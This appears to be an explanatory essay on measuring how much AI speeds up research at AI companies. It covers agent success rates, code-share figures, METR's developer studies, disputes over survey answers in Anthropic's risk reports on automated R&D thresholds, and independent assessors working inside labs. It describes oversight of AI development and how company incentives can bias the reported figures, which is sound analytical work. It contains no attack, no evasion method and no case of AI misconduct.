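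A success rate comes closer to measuring research, but it depends on which tasks people delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If easy tasks grew from 26% to 72% of what researchers delegated, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46%, the same increase OpenAI reported. The agents have almost certainly improved as well, but the overall rate can't separate their improvement from the change in tasks, and OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed.

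OpenAI's September analysis used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If the October figure also leaves out these tasks, and a third of all tasks were uncertain and had actually failed, the true success rate would be 31% instead of 46%.

Anthropic's 26% is the share of all research and development work that Claude "leads", weighted by how long people would take to do it. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision. OpenAI's 46% covers only delegated tasks, so the two figures can't be compared. If Claude overrates its own part by a constant amount, the 26% will be too high but the upward trend will be real. A newer version of Claude with a different bias could distort the trend too.

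Companies also quote the share of their code that AI writes. This share is easy to count where tools label their own commits, but it overstates AI's effect on research. Dubach (2026) estimates that writing code is 25–35% of the work of software development. If AI wrote all the code instantly and the other work took as long as before, a project would go only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. In practice, the other work may take longer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but extra time spent reviewing code offset part of the gain.

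The alternative is to measure how quickly the finished models improve. This shows how fast research is going, but not how much of it AI is doing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, points out that estimating AI's contribution also requires estimating how much came from human researchers and from extra computing power. It adds that such measures lag behind the research, because progress is visible only once a model has improved.

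### When a company gains from a low number

A journal author usually has a reason to understate AI use, whereas a company that sells AI agents has a reason to overstate it, because a high figure for AI's role in its own research is good advertising for its products. Submitters to Agents4Science had a similar incentive, since they needed AI to have done most of the work.

The incentive changes when a high number would trigger a safety commitment. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and was not very close to it. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy to settle the matter, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The main survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

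METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. The survey was titled as a test for the threshold, and it told staff that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out. One table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged respondents towards low answers.

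Five of the 16 participants at first gave a riskier answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the other eleven, and reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic was expected to correct this after METR criticized it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

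In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

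"Not yet by a factor of 2" is a defensible description of 1.97, but readers of the public report could not have known how close the number was to 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and it gave METR the document that exposed the difference. Anyone tracking these figures should ask what a company stood to lose from a higher or lower one, because the same company can have a reason to exaggerate in a product announcement and to be cautious in a risk report.

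### Honest people who misjudge the effect

METR also doubted that staff could answer such a survey accurately even if they tried, because of its earlier experiment with software developers. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had cut the time by about 20%.

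These developers had no reason to hide or exaggerate anything. They knew which tasks they had used AI for, but they were wrong even about whether it helped or hindered them. People can know whether they used AI and for what, but to declare how much it helped, they have to estimate how the work would have gone without it.

Authors may still be able to judge the extent of AI use in some ways. For example, an author may know that a model drafted four of a paper's six sections without knowing whether the paper took less time. The experiment undermines claims about speed, which the company surveys and risk reports need, more than it undermines claims about who wrote what.

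The 19% itself is out of date. METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
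| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Such tasks would have shown the largest benefit. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part.

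The study also had a problem that affects any record of time. Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, and couldn't easily report how long a task had taken. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run at least four agents at once at their daily peak. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, which makes its contribution harder to measure.

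OpenAI's November report included a survey question that didn't require people to estimate speed. The median of 101 respondents would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But the trade was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's trial would probably have given a high figure too.

### A declaration rate that doubles

Suppose that 5% of AI safety papers declare AI use in one year and 10% do a few years later. Even if no non-users declare AI use, this rise doesn't show that AI's role in safety research has doubled. As with the rise at the JAMA Network journals, AI use could have doubled, or it could have stayed the same while users became twice as likely to declare it.

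| | Papers that used AI (U) | Reporting rate (s) | Declaration rate (D) | Undeclared papers that used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 50% | 10% | 5% | 47% |
| Later year, if use spread | 90% | 11% | 10% | 89% |
| Later year, if authors became more open | 50% | 20% | 10% | 44% |

In one history AI use nearly doubled while authors stayed about as open as before, and in the other AI use did not change but authors became more open. The last column shows how to tell them apart. A random audit of 50 papers without a declaration would find AI use in about 44 of them in the first history and about 22 in the second. An audit that caught only 80% of the cases would find about 36 or 18, a difference that is still easy to see. Counting declarations across far more papers would not help, because the expected count is the same in both histories.

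Once nearly everyone uses AI, the declaration rate no longer provides information about use. If U is 100%, then D equals s, and a rise in declarations must mean that authors have become more willing to declare or that the rules have changed. Some workplaces are already close to this point. Johnston and colleagues describe use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as nearly universal within the company, so a yes-or-no question there would measure only whether people fill in forms.

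The useful question for safety research is therefore what AI did, and declarations can answer some versions of it better than others.

| Question | What a declaration can contribute | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Which model graded the answers in this safety test? | Probably enough, if the form asks for the name and version | An occasional check against the code |
| Did AI suggest the hypothesis? | Some evidence, if authors noticed and are willing to admit it | Logs or a decision record for a sample of papers |
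| What share of safety papers used AI? | A minimum, if non-users rarely declare | Random audits |
| How much of a company's research does AI do? | Very little | Usage logs, and someone independent to interpret them |
| How much faster does AI make research? | Almost nothing | Experiments or benchmark trends, and access to unpublished models |

The first row is the easiest to fix, because a grader's identity is part of the method and naming it doesn't reduce the credit authors get. Papers may already name the grader in their methods sections, where a search of AI declarations would miss it.

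### Assessors inside the companies

Assessing the last two rows requires someone who can see unpublished data and has no stake in the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had staff working inside Anthropic, whose combined hours came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

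METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9, Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

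That 80% is a judgement by well-informed people, not a measurement. The study had no control group, and most of the benchmarks have clear right answers, unlike much research. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld information that could speed up other developers, which is a real concern with research on building AI faster. METR was allowed to disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

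The terms of access have improved. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report, Anthropic could veto publication, although it didn't do so or redact anything. Under an arrangement Anthropic announced in October, six METR staff have access much like an employee's, and the company can require narrow redactions but can't block their reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

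Outsiders reading only the public documents could not have found the missing survey answer in February or the 1.97 figure in August. That is a strong argument for using assessors, even if readers have to take some of their conclusions on trust.

However, METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve, and a company could automate its safety research much faster or slower than the rest of its research. Assessors with the same access could measure the automation of safety research directly by picking 20 safety tests at random from the documents a company publishes with a new model. For each test, they could use the logs to find which model wrote the questions, which ran the test and which graded the answers. The company could then publish the models' names beside each result, which would reveal far less to competitors than the evidence Anthropic redacted.
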